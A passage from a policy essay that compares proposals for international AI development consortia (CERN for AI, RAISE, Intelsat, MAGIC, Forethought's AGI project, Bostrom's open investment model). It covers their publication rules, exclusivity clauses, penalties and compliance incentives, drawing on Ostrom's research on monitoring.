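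A funder could also object to publishing the harmless paper. Companies may fund a programme in exchange for part of the intellectual property, and one of them might want to patent the detection method before the researchers publish. Horizon Europe's default rules would give it 15 days to object. Petropoulos and colleagues do not propose a prior notice requirement or say who would settle the dispute.

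A more serious gap is that the directors choose the tier before anyone knows the results. If the Zurich researchers discovered that their method could also strip out a model's safeguards, the finding would already be on university computers with low security, and partial members might have seen it. The programme's expert panel could raise the alarm, but the plan includes no procedure for moving a programme to the upper tier. (McMillan and Abelson made a similar mistake in 1940, when they published a step towards plutonium without seeing its importance.)

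It is also unclear what full members would receive. Juijn and colleagues would give governments upper-tier research only if they met strict cybersecurity standards, so a full member that failed to meet them could apparently vote on releasing a model without being allowed to see the research behind it.

### The Oxford blueprint

A second plan gives members more rights but promises the public less. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing power that cannot keep up with the most advanced models on their own. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers.

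Their main argument is about sovereignty. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied, while avoiding them could leave it behind economically and militarily. By the blueprint's projections, which it treats with caution, a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. American companies together expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, roughly ten times the three-year budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership need not match this spending if it bets on new methods.

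On openness, they suggest only that members could regularly share research findings with each other. They expect the partnership's most valuable knowledge to be trade secrets rather than patents, because leading laboratories avoid revealing important techniques. The Centre for Future Generations would publish research by default, with exceptions for dangerous findings, whereas this partnership would have reasons to keep even safe discoveries from outsiders.

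Members would have guaranteed access to the models, at low cost to their companies. All of them might share the licensing rights, or each might receive rights in proportion to the money, computing power, data or staff it contributed. Under the proportional version, a small country could have weaker rights to a model because it contributed less, even if every other member trusted that country. The Centre for Future Generations would base access to sensitive work more on trust and security.

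In a note, Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the shared models, run them centrally for members, release them openly, or combine these options. They assume licensing for illustration. They also expect that members with different interests would have more trouble than a single state in deciding to withhold a model from everyone else. That seems plausible for a model with commercial uses, but less so for one that all the members consider a weapon. A country outside the partnership would still depend on foreign suppliers, as the bridge powers want to avoid doing.

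The blueprint is a short memo with no penalties, no procedure for approving papers and no restrictions on members' own research. It reads more as a case for starting negotiations than as a set of rules.

### What the EU has set up

The EU's own project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), is much smaller. The Commission announced it in October 2025, and EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". It started in November with €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. That is less than 0.5% of the budget Petropoulos and colleagues proposed. Horizon Europe has a further €600 million for access to "AI gigafactories", the large computing centres the EU plans to build.

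RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The European Commission was then recruiting academics for a board whose tasks include recommending how to govern RAISE. The Commission intends to develop the project further under the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

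RAISE, the EU's "CERN for AI", does not appear to have published its own publication terms. Projects with Horizon Europe grants would normally follow that programme's publication rules, but RAISE also receives money from the Digital Europe Programme, whose terms can differ. RAISE researchers may therefore be working under much the same contracts as researchers in any other EU project.

In *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations welcomed the Commission's ambition but called RAISE a "passive, virtual network". RAISE can help academics get computing power, but it has no team of its own to train a frontier model. The centre also expected important decisions to need support from at least 14 member states. RAISE mainly funds open science and has little need for an upper security tier yet, so it won't show whether the centre's tiers would work.

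### Whether CERN is the right comparison

CERN can promise to publish everything because a better measurement of the Higgs boson has no immediate use for an army or a competitor, whereas a better way to train a cyber model might be useful to both. In an assessment after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, Chatham House noted that CERN concentrates on pure science. It added that if researchers need to copy a company's model to test it, the copying could damage the company's business and help the model spread before it has been properly tested.

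The tiered design largely meets this objection for models, because the institute could publish harmless ones and restrict the rest. But it would also give the institute a financial reason to call a model dangerous, because restricted models bring in money. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that income from an in-house service could exceed the cost of the research programmes. The Mission Alignment Board might notice if the institute mislabelled a model, but it can only audit and advise.

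Another objection is that a joint laboratory would add a competitor to the race. In Gan's model, if a fourth laboratory joined on equal terms and nothing else changed, the threshold for waiting another month would rise from about 8.3 percentage points to about 12.3, so all four would be more inclined to hurry. A public institute that didn't care about winning would add less pressure, but both European plans aim for models at or near the frontier, partly for economic and military advantage.

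Some proponents would avoid the problem by reducing the number of competitors. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues for combining frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, prefers an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large companies or single states. Both gave feedback on the Centre for Future Generations' plan, but the institute it proposes would not absorb other projects.

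The centre would answer that a public laboratory would pursue trustworthy designs that companies neglect and set an example for them to follow. That is a reasonable case for the laboratory's basic research, but it doesn't answer the objection to training frontier models. Security tiers don't answer it either, because a secret model can alarm competitors as much as a public one.

Critics who expect serious danger from AI within a few years often object that another laboratory is the wrong priority. They argue that researchers already know of many precautions companies could take, and that governments should first agree on limits and create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A joint institute can suspend its members but has no authority over a company in California or Shenzhen.

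Proponents reply that governments can build both a joint laboratory and an inspection agency. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an agency that would verify how countries use computing power. Only countries that committed to safe practices could import large numbers of advanced chips. The joint project would carry out frontier training runs in one facility, and the agency would supervise how it shared the models. Belfield proposes a similar combination. Both schemes enforce their rules through control over chips, so the critics are right that a laboratory alone would not have that power. Belfield concedes that the institutions may take years or decades to build, and that the case for them would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much computing power.

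The Centre for Future Generations' institute could at least develop some of the tools for enforcement. Its hardware programme might produce chips with tamper-resistant features that help inspectors verify what a data centre is doing. The tiers don't address the objection about enforcement, because they only control who may see the institute's own work.

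## Consortia that forbid separate development: Intelsat, MAGIC and an Intelsat for AGI

The Centre for Future Generations' proposed institute would leave France free to support Mistral. Other proposals would forbid anyone outside a single project to develop the most advanced AI. This amounts to an exclusivity clause between states, enforced by law, unlike the voluntary agreements between AI companies. The project would ultimately aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites and set out to run the only one.

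### Who controlled Intelsat

The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone, but chose to share one with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes this choice to the Cold War. American officials thought a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries, and expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise run a monopoly. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements establishing Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. They received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the consortium's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company created under an American law,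 managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology.

Each member's share of the vote depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the United States needed some European support. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

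The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They settled for the best terms they could get and a promise to renegotiate. The renegotiation produced the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), which members signed in 1971 and which came into force in 1973.

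Each state had one vote in the new Assembly of Parties, which dealt with general policy. The Board of Governors ran the business, and its votes still depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40%. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. On a board of 20, a member with half of the relevant traffic would cast 40% of the votes, and each of the other 19 governors would gain about half a percentage point. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40% could therefore block a proposal alone unless almost all the other governors supported it.

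### The rule on separate satellites

The interim agreements did not allow regional satellite systems. The United States wanted to keep it that way, while other members wanted networks of their own. They compromised on Article XIV, which let members set up separate systems but required them to consult Intelsat beforehand. The procedure depended on what the satellites were for:

| Purpose of the separate satellites | Who gave the findings | What the findings covered |
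|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services, such as telephone calls and television transmission | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility with Intelsat's satellites |
| International public services | Assembly of Parties, advised by the board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and any obstacle to direct links through Intelsat |
| Specialised services, such as weather observation | Assembly of Parties, advised by the board | Technical compatibility |
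| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. In a 1991 law thesis, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, Hadar concludes that its recommendations did not legally bind the member and that the agreements provided no remedy if the member ignored them. The duty to consult was binding, but the treaty set no deadline for starting. In a 1984 memorandum, Intelsat's Director General argued that a member broke the treaty if it failed to consult, withdrew from the procedure, or started so late that it could no longer change its plans.

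The test of economic harm was vague. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to rule out any harm, while many other states wanted to rule out only "substantial" harm. New Zealand suggested "significant", and the treaty adopted that word without defining it. In practice, the board compared Intelsat's expected costs and charges with what they would have been if Intelsat had carried the new system's traffic itself.

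Research was largely exempt from Article XIV. When France and Germany planned an experimental satellite called Symphonie, the board decided that the article did not cover experiments, but still expected members to coordinate voluntarily if there was a risk of interference. An experimental satellite came fully under the article if its owners later used it for commercial traffic. Members could therefore learn how to build satellites even though Intelsat restricted what they sold.

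A state that failed to comply with an obligation could lose its membership. The Assembly had to consider the state's defence before it could treat the state as having withdrawn. If a state had appointed a telecommunications company to take part on its behalf, the company had three months to correct a breach before the board could suspend its rights. But members were not obliged to follow recommendations, so a member that consulted Intelsat and then ignored the answer risked little. Another clause required members to act consistently with the treaty's principles, which included the aim of a single global system. Since the treaty also allowed separate systems, this clause would have been a weak basis for expelling anyone.

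A state could easily leave Intelsat by giving three months' notice, as Taiwan's government did in September 1976. A departing state lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, and its investor normally still had to pay its share of commitments Intelsat had already made.

### When members built their own

Members began building their own domestic systems in the 1970s, and regional systems followed in the 1980s, including Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East. Intelsat reviewed several of the regional plans and found that they would take little or no traffic from it. It also accepted Algeria's use of Intersputnik, a small rival network that the Soviet Union had launched in 1971. Intelsat sometimes had to prompt members to consult it, as in 1982, when its Director General invited Colombia and France to begin consultations.

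By 1991, according to Hadar, Intelsat had made only one negative finding on economic grounds. It concerned Orion, a private American system that planned to carry traffic across the Atlantic. Orion launched a satellite in 1994, so the finding at most delayed it. The technical side of the procedure worked better. Members generally met Intelsat's compatibility conditions, and they had reason to, because interference would also have harmed their own satellites.

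The restriction lost its main supporter in November 1984, when Reagan (1984) declared in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest", though he promised to consult Intelsat about them. *The New Cable-TV Act*, an article from the time, reports that Intelsat had campaigned in Washington for two years against such a decision and urged other members to block new systems.

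Intelsat got some protection from an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In 1985 the commission conditionally approved the first private satellite systems but barred them from connecting to the public telephone network, which left Intelsat its core business. Operators had to write this limit into their contracts with customers. PanAmSat launched the first private transoceanic satellite in 1988, and in the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

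Intelsat thus required members to consult but never stopped one from building a system. It still had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, mainly because hardly anyone else could build and launch a competing network. The United States controlled the rockets, and it launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only on condition that France and Germany did not use it commercially. That condition restricted them much more effectively than anything in Article XIV. European countries then developed their own rocket. The two proposals to reserve advanced AI for one project rely on a similar bottleneck, the specialised chips that developers need for large training runs.

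### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States would create it by treaty, perhaps starting with the United States, China and a small group of supporters, and would have to promise early on that every other country could join. All members would share the benefits, which would probably begin with scientific results from narrow systems, for example in medicine. The consortium would move on to general-purpose AI only if it judged its systems safe enough.

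Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for training runs outside MAGIC. Runs above the lower one would need closer monitoring, reports and audits. Members would by default prohibit runs above the higher one, set at 10^24 arithmetic operations. StarCoder would have been legal, since its processors could have done at most about 4 × 10^23 operations in the hours BigCode used them, even at full speed. Narrow uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection could continue.

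MAGIC would itself proceed slowly. It would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones, and would stop if it failed. Its proposers concede there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind, so the consortium might spend years at this stage while its members kept the ban in force.

MAGIC's facility would have no connection to outside networks, and staff would work in separate compartments, subject to background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no time limit. MAGIC would check its results for dangers before sharing them even with researchers from member countries, partly because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the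 largest models more powerful.

Most member states would therefore be bound by the ban without seeing the research it protected. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to join anyway for the economic benefits and the reduced danger, and suggest that many states join the moratorium but few take part in the research. This protects secrets, but governments would have to trust reports of progress and safety that they cannot check. LIGO's members accept long delays before publication, but they can read the drafts in the meantime.

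Member states would require companies that rent out computing power to detect and block forbidden runs. These companies already track how much their customers use. The member states would verify each other's enforcement and might also keep a register of advanced chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have a conflict of interest, because they rent out computing power and also develop AI. A government would need its own inspectors to know what these companies were doing in their own data centres.

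A state that refused to join or broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make the chips. The proposal includes no lesser penalties for smaller breaches, no procedure for deciding whether a state has committed a breach, and no exit clause. A state that left would presumably face the same controls as one that never joined, but it might keep the knowledge of any of its citizens who had worked at the facility.

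*Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risks that includes MAGIC, argues that a global cap on computing power would free the consortium from competitive pressure. Such a cap depends on political agreement, which Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They imagine that bans in the United States and a few other countries could come first and later form the basis of a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would ask companies to abandon frontier models before it had shown that a safe version was possible.

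### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a tentative, more commercial plan, with a draft treaty in plain English. Its writer expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that are important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. The founders would encourage China to join, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

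Members would invest in the project, receive a share of its profits and agree not to train frontier models outside it. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The shares would be as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
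| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, release its weights or enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

Companies would hold equity without votes, and the plan does not specify whether their shares would still count in the total. If they did not, and companies bought all of the last 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. Only the second condition, the rule about founding members, would then give US allies a veto. The draft treaty leaves that rule out, so as written it might not constrain the United States at all.

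The treaty would forbid members from training a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved. Members would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not substantially automate AI research. The ceiling is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and has an exception, so ordinary commercial development could go much further than under MAGIC. The project could change the figure as methods improved.

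Forethought's secrecy proposals focus on the models. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founding members, if technically possible, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the American government tried to seize control. If each leader could use a switch alone, a single member such as New Zealand could halt the entire project. This would be a strong check on the United States, but it would also invite blackmail or sabotage.

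The draft has no rule on scientific papers. The project would own the intellectual property, and members have no stated right to see the research. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, so the project would be less open than Intelsat in this respect.

Countries outside the project would also have a reason to respect the limit. Those that verifiably stayed below it and did not attack members would be in "good standing" and would receive part of the profits, paid access to the project's released models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade. The project would decide a non-member's standing by its procedure for major decisions. But the draft does not create an inspectorate to verify compliance or specify who would investigate an accusation.

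It is also unclear what penalty a founding member would face. The United States' allies would be unlikely to threaten it with a loss of AI-related trade when half of the project's computers were on American soil. They could switch off the data centres or refuse to decrypt the weights, but either measure would destroy much of the value of their own investment.

The draft has no exit clause, so a member that wanted to leave would not know whether it could sell its equity, when the limit on its own training runs would end, or what would happen to its portion of the encrypted weights. Under the draft, members would instead replace the treaty with definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat also began with an interim deal, and its members used the renegotiation to reduce American control. Members of the AGI consortium may have less bargaining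 power after AGI exists, because a country that already has access to it would depend much less on its allies.

Forethought argues that the United States would accept these limits to share costs, draw on foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. American allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Such threats seem unlikely today, but would become more plausible if governments came to believe that whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else.

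### Why ideas are harder to police than computers

A large training run is hard to hide. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, allowing for typical inefficiency. A thousand of them would reach MAGIC's ceiling in about a month. Reaching Forethought's ceiling in the same time would take a million, and their power supply would be visible to the electricity company and probably to satellites. Few firms make such chips, so governments can also track them from the factory.

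This approach works less well as researchers find ways to train models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a developer could achieve with 10^24 operations what had once taken 10^27. A government would have to look for a thousand chips instead of a million. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the ceiling over time, but this would bring universities and small companies under the ban.

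The alternative is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed this in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs and track chips to verify the limits. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category could include a way to train a large model on scattered consumer hardware that inspectors do not track.

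This would close a gap, but the ban on research would be much harder to enforce. A few people can work out an algorithm with a whiteboard and a small computer, and their electricity use would not reveal the work. Inspectors would have to rely on informants, interviews, leaked documents and changes in what well-known researchers published. Soviet physicists noticed the American bomb programme through such a change in publications. Inspectors would also need enough expertise to recognise forbidden ideas, and would learn any they found.

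The line between permitted and forbidden work would often be unclear. A mathematician who found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers might help weather forecasters and AI developers equally. A safety researcher who discovered how a model stores facts might show someone how to store them more efficiently. A developer can check a project against a limit on computing operations before starting, but a limit on research would require someone to judge what the project might lead to, often before the researchers knew.

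A government that discovers an illegal training run can switch off the computers and delete the weights, but it can't make a researcher forget an illegal discovery. It can punish her, though publishing the details of the charge might spread the idea. Governments could limit the harm to research by restricting only a short list of methods and letting an independent panel review the list. Even then, researchers in nearby fields might avoid legal topics for fear of an investigation, and other scientists couldn't check work that nobody could openly discuss.

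### Whether one project would be safer

A single project would control a technology that could give its owner great economic and military power. If one government or faction captured the project, there would be no competing laboratory to turn to. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power among the main disadvantages of such a project compared with regulated private companies.

It replies that the realistic alternatives may concentrate power even more. No foreign government could veto deployment by a purely American government project. A coalition of democracies would be harder to turn into a dictatorship, because each government would fear losing power to the others and would demand safeguards. This argument is reasonable but limited, because in this plan the United States would make most decisions alone. The safeguards would therefore depend on the few major decisions it could not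 make alone and on the kill switches.

The coalition would also leave out most of humanity. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give several countries any real say. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but the Security Council might paralyse it. MAGIC is formally more inclusive because any country could join, but its members would still depend on the small group of states and scientists with access to the facility.

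A monopoly might not be safer, either. Both proposals would eventually build very powerful AI, and Forethought wants to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would speed up development. Forethought considers an earlier arrival of AGI worthwhile because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop at dangerous moments. But the project might not stop, because investors would be waiting for profits and the United States might see a military advantage in continuing.

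Gan's model of competing laboratories supports part of the argument, because a project without rivals would delay for a much smaller reduction in danger than any of three competitors would. But if one equally strong competitor stayed outside the treaty, the project would wait another month only if doing so reduced the danger by at least about 4.3 percentage points. That is roughly half the reduction required with three competitors, so about half of the improvement would be lost. A US-led project that excluded China, or that China declined to join, could easily be in this position.

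A single project would also be more vulnerable to its own mistakes, because no second group could test its claims as CMS can test those of ATLAS. If MAGIC wrongly concluded that a model was safe, outsiders would have neither the data nor the legal right to train a similar model and find the error. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would allow some independent checking, but it would also give more people access to the secrets.

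A slow, bureaucratic international body might also fall behind competitors that ignored the treaty, or handle a dangerous model incompetently. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after it was founded, which is encouraging. But it was building a type of satellite that engineers already understood, and a failed launch would have threatened the public far less than the dangers these proposals are meant to address.

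### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development with companies. In the open global investment model he set out in 2025, one or more corporations would develop AGI under rules made by the government of their home country, probably the United States. People, companies and governments worldwide could buy shares. He argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments would invent for AGI, and that current owners and officials are more likely to accept it.

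Shares would carry both profits and votes, but not necessarily in the same proportion. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote, a second class has ten and a third has a thousand. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, while the company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. Bostrom hopes that a government with a large stake would have less reason to race against the company or try to seize it.

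The host government could still block a dangerous product or stop training until the company met safety standards. In exchange, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries, so that no single government could easily take all of them. These measures would provide the same protection against the United States that Forethought seeks, without a treaty organisation.

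The obvious objection to the model is that rich people would have most of the influence. Bostrom responds by comparing it with an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). The coefficient for world share ownership is probably between 0.90 and 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. This is a fair comparison with a national project, but it is less informative about a treaty that reserved equity for countries according to their population.

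Open investment would not necessarily end the race. With several companies, competition would continue much as it does now, and if one company gave up a harmful but profitable product, a rival might sell it instead. Bostrom also describes a version with a single company, which governments could help by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. This would be close to the monopoly that MAGIC and Forethought propose, with a profit motive added. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

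Under either version, each company would decide what to publish, subject to the law and the votes of its shareholders. Owning shares would not by itself stop a country from training its own models, so there would be no exclusivity clause to break. An investor who lost confidence in the company could sell its shares, which is simpler than any exit MAGIC or Forethought's draft gives a member state.

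## What makes members comply, and what control costs in openness and trust

An investor in Bostrom's AI company could leave by selling shares. In most of the other groups, a member that breaks the rules risks losing something it can't sell, such as early data, a vote or a place in the project. The table compares the groups.

| Case | Publication by default | Who reviews first | Limits on independent work | Heaviest penalty | Known use of a penalty |
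|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breit committee, 1940 | Harmless fission papers only | The committee | None | None | None |
| CERN | Yes, by treaty | The collaboration, such as ATLAS | None | Expulsion | Suspension of Russia as an observer, 2022 |
| LIGO | Yes, after three internal circulations | Reviewers, editors and all members | Approval for papers on unreleased data; no competing collaboration | Expulsion | None known |
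| BigScience and BigCode | Yes, with licence limits on use | No general rule | None | Permanent ban (probable at BigCode) | None reported |
| Horizon Europe projects | Yes, after 15 days' notice | Any partner whose interests are at stake | Set by each agreement | Removal from the project | None known |
| NIST consortium | Prescribed wording about the consortium | NIST's public affairs office | None known | "Appropriate action" | None known |
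| MLCommons | Yes, for all results not withdrawn | Competing submitters | None | Ban on submissions or permanent non-compliant label | Some results invalidated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each member decides | No shared review | None on research; limits on using others' findings | None published | None known |
| White House accord | No duty to publish audits | An auditor the company chooses | None | None | None |
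| CERN for AI (proposal) | Yes, unless dangerous | Undefined for papers | None | Loss of membership | Not yet possible |
| Intelsat | Technical data free to members | No general rule | Consultation before separate satellites | Loss of membership | None known |
| MAGIC (proposal) | No | The consortium | Ban on large training runs | Chip export controls; prison for leaks | Not yet possible |
| Forethought's AGI project (proposal) | No stated rule | No stated rule | Approval for very large training runs | Loss of AI-related trade | Not yet possible |

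Only CERN and MLCommons are known to have imposed penalties, and neither clearly punished a member for publishing too soon. CERN acted because of a war, and MLCommons invalidates some results for innocent reasons, such as a late product. For the other groups, the lack of known penalties could mean that members obey the rules, that nobody notices breaches, or that the group handles them privately.

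### When a breach pays

Suppose expulsion is the only penalty. A member expects to gain g from a breach, the others would detect it with probability p, and continued membership is worth V, the difference between what the member would get inside the group and outside it.

A member that complies keeps V. One that breaks the rule gains g and keeps V only if nobody detects it, so its expected total is g + (1 − p)V. Complying is the better choice if V is greater than this total, which simplifies to:

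g < pV

The numbers below are invented. A company could gain 10 by announcing a joint result before the others agree.

| Situation | g | p | V | pV | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | No |
| Better monitoring | 10 | 0.8 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Better monitoring, more secrecy | 10 | 0.8 | 11 | 8.8 | No |

Secrecy lowers V in the last row because members see less of each other's work and can publish less of their own. The group needs to detect just over 67% of breaches when V is 15, and 91% when V is 11. If V fell below 10, even detecting every breach would not be enough. A new control therefore strengthens compliance only if it raises p by a larger factor than it reduces V.

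The condition also assumes that the group expels every member it catches. If it catches 80% of offenders but only 80% of the votes to expel them succeed, the real probability of expulsion is 64%. The expected loss is then 9.6, which is less than the member gains from the breach. This is a particular problem for groups that need a two-thirds majority to expel someone.

V also shrinks as a project nears its end. If membership is worth 3 a year and five years remain, V is 15. With three years left, V is 9, so the company would gain by announcing early even if it were sure to be expelled. A follow-up project that admits only members in good standing would give the company a reason to wait.

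### Why the leading member may have the least to lose

The strongest member often gets the most from a consortium, but it can also do the most alone. Suppose a small institute gets 20 from membership and would manage 5 outside, while a large AI company gets 30 and would manage 26. If expelled, the institute would lose 15 (its V) and the company only 4. A breach worth 10 would therefore leave the company better off even if the others were certain to expel it.

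Expelling the company would also hurt the other members more than expelling the institute would, because they would lose the company's computers and staff. This gives them a reason to overlook the breach, and the company probably knows it. The company may also gain more from a breach, since it can turn an early result into a product.

A group can give its leader a larger V by offering something the leader can't build alone, such as a dataset the other members own jointly. It could also offer more votes, but the leader might use them to block its own punishment.

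### What the condition leaves out

Some members comply because they gave their word or feel loyal to colleagues, without weighing g, p and V. Reputation also matters. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes science as an economy in which researchers put in effort in exchange for priority and reputation, and notes that scientists also coordinate through social trust.

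Reputation is fairly easy to add to this calculation. If being caught also meant a loss of standing worth 2, the expected loss in the last row of the table would rise from 8.8 to 10.4, and the company would comply. This only works if outsiders learn of the breach, so a consortium that keeps its disputes secret gives up some of the deterrent, although it also protects the reputations of members who turn out to be innocent.

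Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. A member may think that a paper falls outside the rules, or that a rule is dangerous because it hides a flaw the public should know about. Better detection would catch more of these members without changing their minds, so the group also needs a way to find out whether they are right.

### Ostrom on monitoring and small penalties

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that they use in common. Many economists had expected such groups to ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner took over.

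In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports that her team screened more than 500 case studies and recorded comparable details for 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Every self-organised group watched for rule-breakers and had local penalties for them. Her team found no group using the "grim trigger", a strategy theorists had often proposed, in which one breach makes everyone stop cooperating.

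The specific rules of successful groups varied so much that Ostrom looked for more general features, which she called design principles. In these groups, monitors answer to the users of the shared resource or are users themselves, and penalties are graduated. Most users have a say in changing the rules, and they can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

The first penalty puzzled her because it was often too small to make a breach unprofitable. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she argues that a small penalty works mainly by informing people. The offender learns that others noticed the breach and would probably notice anyone else's. The rest of the group learns that someone is checking, which matters because many people cooperate only while they believe that most others do. In terms of the condition, a warning raises members' estimates of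 p without changing V.

Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less as the group put more into it. Purely self-interested players would have put a total of 64 tokens into the shared investment, but the group would have earned the most by putting in 36.

- Players who could not talk put in even more than 64.
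- Players who could talk face to face earned much more, although nobody could enforce their promises.
- When players could pay to fine each other, they reduced the overuse but spent so much on fines that their net earnings suffered.
- Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum, after subtracting the fines.

A field experiment in Colombia compared an imposed rule with communication. Villagers in ten villages played a similar game about harvesting trees. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In the other five, the researchers announced a harvest limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection in each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Ostrom reports that the villagers under the rule took more than those who could talk. By the compliance condition, a 1-in-16 chance of inspection would deter a gain of 10 only if the penalty exceeded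 160. The rule may also have made people less willing to hold back voluntarily.

Studies of real forests have found similar results. In one comparison, 76 legally protected forests were no denser on average than 87 others. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, those that did more monitoring tended to have denser forests, even after the researchers allowed for how organised the groups were and how much they depended on the forest. People may also monitor a good forest more carefully, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the difference monitoring caused.

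### How well Ostrom's findings have held up

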